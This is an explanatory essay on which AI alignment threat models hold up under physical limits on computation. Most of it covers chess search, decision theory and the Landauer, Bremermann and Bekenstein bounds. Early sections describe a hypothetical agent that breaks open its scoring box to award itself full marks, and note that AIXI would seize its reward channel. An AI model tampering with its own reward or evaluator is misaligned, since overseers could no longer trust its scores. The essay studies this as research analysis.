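# Which AI Alignment Threat Models Survive Physical Limits on Computation

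## Why some AI risk arguments assume unlimited computation

Much of the early theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, concerns agents that nobody could build. These agents weigh every possible explanation of what they observe, compare every possible plan, or run whole copies of other minds to predict them. Physics rules most of this out because any computer has limited matter and time. The Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein bounds set numerical limits on a machine's heat, speed and storage. Whether an argument about the dangers of such agents also applies to ones that could be built depends on what the argument needed the computation for.

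*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that always picks the best of all possible plans. A box repeatedly shows the agent a picture with some questions about it, waits for the answers and scores them. The agent treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box and discards those that conflict with what the box has done so far. It uses the remaining programs, with more weight on the simpler ones, to predict the score that each course of action would bring, then takes the one with the highest predicted score. If the box is indestructible, the agent becomes very good at answering questions. If the box can break, the top-scoring plan is very likely to involve opening it and altering it to give full marks forever, because the agent searches all plans and ignores how each score comes about.

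No machine could search every possible plan. If a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. A computer that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10⁸⁰ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The argument's conclusion might seem to apply to a much smaller agent as well, but a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* suggests that it may depend on the search being complete. The commenter writes the agent out as code, with a loop that grades every plan, including plans that earn a high grade by fooling the grader. Such an agent evaluates what would happen if it ran a given plan, but not what would happen if it generated its plans by a given method. Any real planner has to settle that second question somehow, because it cannot list every plan.

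A *threat model* is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, including the premises it depends on. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides it into a development model of how people come to build powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. For the older picture of AI as a utility maximiser, an agent that picks whatever scores best on a fixed measure of value, Shah gives a risk model in which the agent seeks power, survival and resources, but puts question marks in place of a development model. He also asks that both models use the same notion of AI. A risk model that needs an *unbounded agent*, a reasoner with no limit on computing time or memory, does not meet this requirement if the development model ends with AI running in a data centre, where both are physically limited.

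### The case for studying impossible agents

Theorists had a reason for starting with unlimited computation, and their favourite illustration is chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon explained how a machine could in principle play perfectly. It lists all its moves, all the replies, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game must end because the rules call a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, giving each side its best move at every turn. Shannon calculated that no machine would ever finish, and turned to what a real one could do, which was to look a few moves ahead and judge the position by a rough formula in which a queen counts 9 and a rook 5. It took 47 more years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion.

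Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI defends assuming unlimited computation in *Unbounded analysis*, on his reference site Arbital. He contrasts Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no chess move does. Poe lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and faster gears would not have given it to him. Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot write a program to solve a problem, even for an unlimited computer, are confused about what solving it involves. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. A problem that can't be solved with unlimited computation therefore can't be solved on a real computer either.

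MIRI gives the example of a Jupiter-sized computer with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nothing outside the program scores its results, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep doing this after its model changed to include the parts of atoms. In 2015, MIRI did not know how to write such a program, even by brute force.

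Assuming unlimited computation is also attractive because it lets researchers specify an agent precisely. Marcus Hutter gave a complete mathematical specification of AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts by weighing every program. So when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant a different agent. *Unbounded analysis* emphasizes this point.

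### What the idealisation can add

The rule about unlimited computers runs only one way. What an unlimited computer cannot do, a real one cannot do. It does not follow that what an unlimited agent *would* do, a real one will do too. Shannon had some fun with this. Two players of unlimited intellect sit down at the board and survey the pieces, and then one of them resigns or they agree a draw. Everything that people recognise as chess belongs to players who cannot see to the end. He also caught Poe in a version of the mistake. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins, and so took the defeats of a supposed chess automaton as evidence of a man inside. (There was a man inside.)

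*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a more serious example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If they play a fixed number of rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last one. Both know this, so cooperating in the round before earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For unbounded players, constant defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Neyman proved that if the players are instead finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists so long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a machine has too few states to count the rounds, so it cannot wait until the last one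 to defect. Someone who studied only unbounded players would conclude that cooperation must break down, although small enough machines can sustain it.

Russell and Subramanian conclude that theorists should study the best program a given machine can run in a given environment, a standard they call bounded optimality. They suspect that ideal designs make poor starting points for real ones, though they admit this is unproven.

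Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He grants that nobody can run an unbounded program, so errors in it go uncaught, and that an idealisation can remove the problem being studied. For example, an agent that can exactly simulate the successor it is building must be larger than that successor, so the question of how an agent could trust an equal or a superior never arises. He also accepts that a setup in which agents reason only by logical proof may create problems of its own, but he challenges anyone who suspects this to show how probabilistic reasoning removes the problem. That is fair for a research puzzle. For a warning about real systems, though, whoever gives the warning seems to have the burden of explaining what a *bounded agent*, one that must decide with finite time, memory and energy, has in common with the ideal one.

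### Uncomputable, infeasible and merely expensive

Arguments about large computations use powers of ten and logarithms. Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. The base-ten logarithm of a power of ten is its exponent, so the logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is 120. A string of 400 bits has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, because each bit has two. Doubling a number adds about 0.3 to its logarithm, so 2⁴⁰⁰ is roughly 10¹²⁰. Much smaller terms in a sum can be ignored, so 10⁵⁰ plus 10⁴⁰ is effectively 10⁵⁰. Physicists also use the natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69.

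By Shannon's figures, a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 10³ possibilities, and 40 such pairs give (10³)⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Checking them all at a million lines a second would take 10¹¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but low by sixteen powers of ten. The same calculation gives the time needed to search fewer moves ahead.

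| Moves ahead, each side | Lines of play | At a million a second | At a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 days | 1 second |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years | 12 days |
| 40 | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ years |

The depth of an exhaustive search, which checks every option, grows only with the logarithm of the computing power available. If each move has 1,000 options, a computer a million times faster can search only two moves further in the same time.

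Looking four moves ahead is *feasible*, though it takes a while on the slower machine. Searching all 40 moves is *infeasible*, meaning computable in principle but beyond the stated physical resources, whether those are a laptop or a planet. The method matters as much as the resources, because many lines of play lead to the same position. Shannon put the number of possible positions at only about 10⁴³, so a method that dealt with each position once would have a task about 10⁷⁷ times smaller.

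A problem is *uncomputable* if no program can solve it, however long the program runs or however large the computer. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. If a program could do this, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Some unbounded analyses nonetheless assume hypercomputation, a hypothetical ability to compute what no program can, and AIXI requires it.

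### Copies and predictors

Several threat models add a second agent that copies or predicts the first, and they rest on two ideas from philosophy.

*Self-locating uncertainty* is not knowing which of several indistinguishable copies or situations one is in. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines a villain, safe in a moon base, who receives a truthful message that his enemies have built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message, and the enemies will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is either one, and so ought to surrender. The principle covers only copies that exist in the same world, so the enemies must have actually built the duplicate, which takes resources. A stronger principle would have people think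 it just as likely that they are brains in vats in some other possible world, which Elga calls absurd. Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even the narrower principle, partly because he thinks it confuses risk with uncertainty.

The other idea is that rational agents may disagree about what a choice is for. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes as follows. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, or nothing if she doesn't, and then leaves.

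*Causal decision theory* recommends the act that causes the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes adds 1,000 dollars whatever the chance that the opaque box is full. A causal agent therefore takes both, and usually finds the opaque one empty. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends this choice, so the dispute continues.

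*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because it expects 990,000 dollars if it does and only 11,000 if it takes both. The usual objection is a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In its simple form, the theory recommends that people in this case give up smoking, even though quitting wouldn't protect them from cancer.

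*Logical decision theory* is a family of newer proposals that includes functional decision theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives its rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." An agent following this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has a model of the agent and the same output therefore determines both the choice and the prediction. The agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't model the agent. *On Functional Decision Theory*, written by a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. If some such theory is right, agents that can never communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other, which is the idea behind acausal trade. How much computation a prediction takes is a separate question,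 and Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use anything from a full simulation to notes on scratch paper.

### Four questions for a threat model

A threat model that leans on large computation can face the same test each time:

1. Which premise needs the computing?
2. Which party must supply it: the attacker, the victim or the designer?
3. How much does it take?
4. Does a cheap approximation serve as well?

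With the scoring box, the premise that requires unlimited computation is that the agent searches through all plans. The agent is the attacker here and must supply the computing itself. For plans of 100 steps with ten options each, the search takes 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, so the premise fails on the third question. The second question matters more than it may seem to, because a shortage of computing weakens an attacker but also hurts a designer who hoped to check every plan in advance, which would take the same 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

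Most of the disagreement is over approximations that take little computation. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complains that fears of superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, whereas complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, defines difficulty exactly. But as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, that theory mainly concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly. A rule of thumb may solve a particular instance, or an agent may find a way to avoid the problem.

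MIRI's essay gives an example of a small search finding a solution that nobody planned. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm, which varies and selects designs over many generations, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design had none of the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. This is a weaker example than what the ideal agent does to its box, because the circuit did not tamper with whatever was scoring it. But the algorithm had tried only a minute fraction of the possible circuits.

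## What the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein bounds say

Calling a search infeasible, rather than just resource-intensive, requires a numerical limit on what a physical machine could do. The Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein bounds each give such a limit in a short formula, but each rests on assumptions that a sufficiently advanced machine might not satisfy.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that *bit erasure*, resetting a bit so that nobody can recover its earlier value, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A machine that gives off one watt of heat, or one joule per second, can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second there. At 3 K, close to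 the temperature of deep space, the same machine could erase up to a hundred times as many.

The argument uses entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic states a system might be in. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it leaves one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. But under the basic laws of physics, two different states never evolve into the same state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must persist somewhere. If it is not elsewhere in the computer's memory, it is in the motion of molecules in the surroundings. The entropy of the surroundings has then risen by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

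This assumes surroundings so large that the heat doesn't change their temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when the surroundings are small or out of equilibrium, or when the erasure has to finish in a limited time. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) describes the first experimental test of Landauer's bound. Bérut and colleagues held a single microscopic particle in a pair of energy wells, one for 0 and one for 1, and slowly tilted the wells to move the particle to the same side wherever it had started. The heat approached kT ln 2 only as they made the cycle longer. Gaudenzi and colleagues later reached the limit several orders of magnitude faster with a quantum system.

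There is still some dispute about which step in processing information must produce entropy. Much of the theory grew out of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses information about a gas's molecules to lower the gas's entropy, apparently without raising entropy elsewhere. On the usual account, entropy rises when the demon erases that information. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the increase to the earlier step of measuring the molecules.

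Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat only for operations that lose information, so it does not limit the number of operations. John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that every logical operation must give off about this much heat, but Landauer showed that this was wrong. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be recovered from the output and no information is lost. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so a machine that keeps only the output loses information.

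### Reversible computing and the cost of errors

*Reversible computation* avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing information. Its standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three input bits and three output bits. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, and no information is erased because those two are kept. Applying the gate a second time undoes it. Other input settings give NOT and copying, which together with AND are enough to build any logical circuit.

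But intermediate results pile up, and clearing them would be erasure. In Charles Bennett's 1973 solution, the machine runs the computation forwards, copies the answer onto blank bits, and then runs the computation backwards. This returns every intermediate bit to its starting value and leaves only the input and the answer. A machine can recover energy in much the same way. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) describes a machine that takes energy from a battery, uses it to operate a logic gate, and returns it afterwards.

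The extra memory needed to make a program reversible depends on the method. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, credit Bennett with keeping the increase to a constant factor. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), however, states that a program that runs for a long time on very little memory may need exponentially more memory to become reversible. For example, a program that takes a million steps while holding only 20 bits would need a record about a million entries long if it recorded what it did at each step. Later methods reduced the memory needed, with trade-offs between memory and running time.

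Correcting errors brings back some of the heat. Noise in any physical machine occasionally causes errors by flipping bits. To correct an error, the machine has to locate it, and the information about its location is random. The machine can expel this information, which produces heat by Landauer's principle, or store it until the memory fills up. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that a computation of t steps, with a small probability ε of an error at each step, produces about t × ε × log₂(1/ε) bits of this information.

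If one in every ten billion operations goes wrong, specifying which one takes about 33 bits, so the machine produces about one bit of waste for every 300 million operations. If a machine at 300 K had no other losses, a watt would be enough for about 10²⁹ operations per second, compared with 3.5 × 10²⁰ if every operation erased a bit. The energy required still grows in proportion to the length of the computation, as Reilly and Lloyd stress, so no noisy machine can compute forever on a fixed supply of energy. But dividing an energy supply by kT ln 2 gives the number of bits that can be erased. The number of operations could be far larger, depending on how reliable the machine is.

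### Bremermann's limit and the theorem that replaced it

A machine that produced no heat would still need time for each step. In 1962, Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than mc²/h bits per second. Here m is the system's mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one kilogram, mc² is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second.

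Bremermann derived his bound by imagining a machine of mass m that represents bits as amounts of energy. It has at most mc² of energy available. If it can measure energy only to within some margin ΔE, it can divide that total into at most mc²/ΔE portions, each allowing one bit. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring energy to within ΔE takes at least a time h/ΔE. The machine can therefore process at most mc²/ΔE bits in each period of h/ΔE. Dividing the bits by the time cancels ΔE and gives a maximum rate of mc²/h bits per second.

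The step about measurement is the weak one. The uncertainty principle for position and momentum concerns two quantities that a particle has, but time is not a property of a particle in the same sense. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) credits Mandelstam and Tamm with working out what the energy-time version means. It concerns how quickly a system can change, not how long a measurement must take. Lloyd notes that Bremermann's limit also ignores nonlinear effects in communication and the possibility that several states share the same energy. According to Deffner and Campbell, Jacob Bekenstein also doubted Bremermann's use of Shannon's theory of communication, which treats noise in a channel as an energy. Bekenstein nevertheless obtained a limit of the same form from thermodynamics and the speed of light. His limit is πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second, where E is energy and ħ is h divided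 by 2π. For one kilogram, this is about 3.9 × 10⁵¹ bits per second, some 28 times Bremermann's limit.

Mandelstam and Tamm showed that a quantum system needs a time of at least h/4ΔE to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from its starting state, where ΔE is the spread of the system's energy around its average. This does not cap the speed of a machine with limited energy, because a state can have a modest average energy and an enormous spread. Margolus and Levitin later supplied such a cap in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proving that the time is also at least h/4E, where E is the average energy above the lowest the system can have.

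Margolus and Levitin's proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts, each with a definite energy and a phase that turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to that energy. The new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when the hands, weighted by the size of each part, cancel out. In the simplest case, half the state has energy zero and half has energy 2E, so the second hand must make half a turn to cancel the first, which takes h/4E. To show that no other combination is quicker, the proof uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0. It sets x to the angle through which each hand has turned and takes the weighted sum over the parts. When the hands cancel, the cosines and the sines both add up to zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so the time t is at least h/4E.

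Lloyd turned this into a limit on computers by assuming that each operation takes some part of the machine to a distinguishable state. A machine with energy E can then do at most 4E/h operations per second. If the whole mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as usable energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs proportionally slower.

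The figure is generous for two reasons. First, Margolus and Levitin show that h/4E applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of different states can reach only 2E/h of them per second, half as many, so each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second. Second, nearly all the energy of an ordinary object is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. For a kilogram of matter that isn't converted into energy, with a bit on each nucleus and gates operated by electromagnetic forces, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

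### Fast computation on little energy

The theorem limits how many distinguishable states a machine passes through. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that the theorem does not limit how much the machine computes.

His machine consists of a set of qubits, the quantum version of bits, that hold the data, and a clock whose position along a line records how many gates the machine has applied. They interact so that whenever the clock moves forward one place, the next gate acts on the data. The clock can be in many places at once, as a quantum wave spread over part of the line. The wave moves along the line like a free particle, and the computation advances with it.

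Jordan makes the wave about as wide as the whole computation is long. He adds a long run of steps that do nothing before the real gates, so that the wave does not start with some of them already done. The wave then crosses the real gates and comes to rest in a second idle run after them. In one worked example, a final measurement has at least an 88% probability of finding the computation complete.

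The Margolus-Levitin theorem holds throughout, but the wave passes through only about three fully distinguishable states during the entire computation, however many gates there are. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are all linked, so the gates stay in order and gate 5 still comes after gate 4.

A broad wave also has very little energy. For a computation of G gates, the energy falls as 1/G², while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G. A computation a thousand times longer therefore runs a thousand times slower on a millionth of the energy, which gives a thousand times more speed per joule, and this ratio can grow without limit. In a second version, the speed stays constant while the spread in energy shrinks, but the average energy is no longer close to the minimum.

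To make the number of gates per second grow without limit, Jordan would have to keep strengthening the forces between the qubits. He leaves open whether any design could avoid that, and whether his machine could be made to withstand noise. The simplest version of the clock needs one qubit for every step, so a million steps need about a million clock qubits. A compressed version would need only about 1,400, but it would require forces that act on six qubits at once, and Jordan has not found a way to combine the compression with forces that act only between neighbours.

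He thinks that a limit on speed probably exists, but that it needs further assumptions. One possible assumption is that the forces between qubits have a maximum strength. Another is that signals have a maximum speed and qubits have a maximum density, since a gate that acts on two qubits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. If neighbouring qubits are as far apart as atoms in a solid, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and signals travel at the speed of light, a gate on two neighbours takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. In a block of 10²⁴ qubits, a typical pair is about 10⁸ spacings apart, which raises the minimum to around 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds.

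*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) also accounts for gravity and the speed of light. Bremermann's limit, mc²/h, grows with mass, but gravity prevents a heavy machine from being arbitrarily small, and light needs time to cross it. The paper therefore replaces mc²/h with an absolute limit of about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever the mass. This limit is plausible for a device that must finish each step everywhere before it starts the next, but less plausible for total output, because two such devices side by side can do twice as much as one.

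So Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is best read as an estimate that combines a theorem with an assumption. Reilly and Lloyd still present the limit as a consequence of the theorem, which is true for conventional designs, where each gate produces a clearly different state. Energy alone does not strictly rule out a threat model that needs a kilogram of matter to exceed this limit, but its defender would also have to explain how the machine gets around the limits on signals, density and forces.

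### The Bekenstein bound and a one-kilogram computer

Jacob Bekenstein proposed that an object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. This is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius.

Bekenstein derived this bound by considering black holes, whose entropy is proportional to the area of their horizon. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, so the black hole must gain at least that much entropy if the total is not to fall. Lowering the object gently to the horizon before letting go can keep the growth in area down to 8πGRE/c⁴, where G is the gravitational constant. Each unit of area carries an entropy of kc³/4ħG, so the black hole gains 2πkRE/ħc. The object cannot have had more entropy than that, and dividing by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits.

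Newton's constant G cancels out of the Bekenstein bound, which suggests that the bound has little to do with gravity. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that it rests only on quantum mechanics and special relativity.

Real objects hold far less than the Bekenstein bound allows. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, with a radius of about 6.2 centimetres, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd calculated that a computer of that mass and volume could store 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, which is smaller by a factor of about 75 billion. He assumed that the machine had turned all its mass into light, because energy can be arranged in the most ways as light. The light would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares these conditions to a thermonuclear explosion. Including 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold. A kilogram of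 ordinary matter, with one bit on each nucleus, would store about 10²⁵ bits.

To correct its errors, this computer would have to radiate them away as heat through its surface. Lloyd finds that at full speed it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in every ten billion operations. Even then it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that it would need to run well below its maximum speed.

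The Bekenstein bound depends on radius, so compressing a computer lowers the limit on its memory. A kilogram compressed into a black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and holds only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly what the bound allows for that size. By the energy argument, its speed is still 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but compression lets the computer work in sequence. In the litre-sized machine, each bit can flip around ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so distant parts have to work mostly on their own. In the black hole, a signal gets round in about the time of one flip. Nobody knows whether such a computer is possible even in principle, because that depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

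### Which information the Bekenstein bound covers

Physicists argued for decades about whether the Bekenstein bound was true, largely because nobody had defined its terms precisely. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) collects counterexamples. Quantum fields between suitable walls can have negative energy, which would make the permitted entropy negative. A long enough coaxial cable coiled inside a sphere can also break the bound if only the energy of the fields is counted. Bekenstein's usual answer was to count the energy of everything, including the cable and walls. That leaves the problem of defining the radius. A particle's quantum wave trails off without ever quite reaching zero, so strictly speaking no finite sphere contains a complete system, not even a hydrogen atom.

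The number of particle types raises a further puzzle. If nature had a million types that differed only in name, someone could store about 20 bits in a single particle by choosing its type, with no extra energy. With enough types, the information would exceed any limit based on energy and size.

*Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Casini, 2008) proves a version of the bound. In quantum field theory, even a region of empty space has entropy, because its fluctuations are entangled with those outside. Casini subtracts this background, so the entropy in his inequality is that of the region with the object in it minus that of the same region when empty. The limit on this entropy replaces the product of radius and energy with a quantity that weights the energy at each point by its distance from the region's boundary, again minus its value for empty space. For an object well inside a large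 region with a flat boundary, the limit is roughly 2πRE/ħc, as in Bekenstein's formula. In some theories, the limit for an object at the centre of a sphere is only half as high.

The difference between the two sides of the bound equals the relative entropy between the region with the object and the region without it. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how easily one can tell two states apart, and it is never negative, so the bound holds. *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2018) describes this as a one-line proof that settled a decades-old problem. The proof also removes the puzzle about types of particle. A million types of particle mean a million types of background fluctuation, which make it harder to tell which type someone has put in. Casini adds that the bound in this form places no new restriction on physics, because it already follows from quantum theory.

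Casini's inequality limits a difference between two entropies, which can be negative and is not obviously an amount of stored information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, therefore asked how much information one person could send to another. In their model, Alice has access to all of space and sends a message by creating a particle of one of several types. Bob is accelerating, which cuts him off from part of space and makes him see faint thermal radiation, called Unruh radiation, that acts as noise. They calculated how much information gets through and compared it with the Bekenstein bound for the region Bob can reach.

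Both ordinary bits and qubits obey the bound. As the number of particle types increases, the amount of information Alice can send rises at first, then levels off at about the bound. If Alice and Bob share entangled particles beforehand, Bob can receive more than the bound allows, but Hayden and Wang do not count this as a real violation because the bound did not include the extra particles.

They do find a real violation with *zero-bits*, a weaker kind of quantum information. With zero-bits, Bob can test whether any message he chooses is the one Alice sent, but he cannot read the message out. The number of zero-bits Alice can send keeps growing with the number of particle types, however strong the noise. The bound applies again once Alice's energy and space are restricted as well as Bob's.

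The calculation covers one kind of channel and particles that don't interact, so its result may not apply to every machine. But it gives no reason to raise estimates of how much information a computer can store, because working memory has to be readable and the readable kinds of information stayed within the bound.

| Bound | Resource limited | Assumption | Known way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer: kT ln 2 of heat per bit | Bit erasures for a given amount of energy | Large surroundings at a steady temperature T | Reversible computation, which leaves only the cost of correcting errors |
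| Bremermann: mc²/h bits per second, replaced by 4E/h operations per second | Speed for a given amount of energy | Each operation produces a fully distinguishable state | Jordan's broad clock wave, unless signal speed and qubit density, or the strength of forces, are also limited |
| Bekenstein: 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | Memory for a given energy and size | In the proved version, entropy and energy are measured relative to empty space | Zero-bits, if only the receiver is restricted; for ordinary bits, a larger or heavier machine |

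## The largest amount of computation physics allows

The bounds on heat, speed and memory apply per joule, per kilogram and per second. Multiplying them by a given amount of matter, energy and time gives a *physical budget*, which is the most operations or bit erasures those resources allow.

### From one star to the observable universe

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Erasing a bit at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's whole output could power at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, or about 4 × 10⁶³ over a billion years (3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds). *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives nearly the same rate, 10⁴⁷ per second, for a structure operating at 290 K with 90% efficiency.

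A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of machines that catches all of a star's light. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) corrects the simple division in two ways. Sunlight arrives with some entropy, which lowers the rate by about 5%. Thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than the simple division assumes, which raises the rate. With both corrections, the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

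A colder sphere would erase more bits per joule, but it would have to be larger, because all the energy it absorbs must leave as radiation. By Wright's formula, a shell at 300 K would be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Cooling it to 30 K would allow ten times as many erasures, but would take a hundred times the radius and ten thousand times the material. If the 30 K shell were one centimetre thick, its mass would be roughly 30,000 times Earth's, while the Sun's planets total about 450 Earth masses. Wright shows that at the Landauer limit, placing more shells inside the outermost one would not increase the total computation. Some writers have proposed such nesting so that each shell could run on the waste heat of the one inside it.

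The second limit is on speed. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had run for the planet's whole history. He rounded his limit up to 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram, then multiplied it by the Earth's mass, 6 × 10²⁷ grams, and by its age, which he took to be 10¹⁰ years, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The product is about 4 × 10⁹² bits, which he gave as roughly 10⁹³. With the modern age of 4.5 billion years, it would be 1.7 × 10⁹² bits.

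This machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Converting the Earth's entire mass into energy would yield 5.4 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for only 2 × 10⁶² erasures at 300 K. The machine could therefore erase at most about one bit for every 10³⁰ it processed.

In 2002, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extended the calculation to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us. He assumed an average matter density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre. If the universe is 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, this matter has an energy of about 2 × 10⁶⁸ joules. Dividing this energy by ħ gives 2 × 10¹⁰² operations per second, and multiplying by the universe's age in seconds gives about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Lloyd ignores factors such as 2π. A shorter version of his formula, the square of the universe's age in units of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, gives 7 × 10¹²¹, so the exponent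 could be off by one or two.

To estimate memory, Lloyd imagines turning all this matter into radiation, as he did with his one-kilogram computer. The number of bits is then roughly the number of operations raised to the power ¾, or 10⁹⁰. If gravity could also store information, the limit might rise to 10¹²⁰ bits, though physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure. Lloyd's figures are also the minimum number of operations and bits a quantum computer would need to directly simulate our universe's history.

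In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computation could be done in the future. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and they assume the cause is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands. In that case, there is a horizon beyond which everything recedes faster than light and can never be reached.

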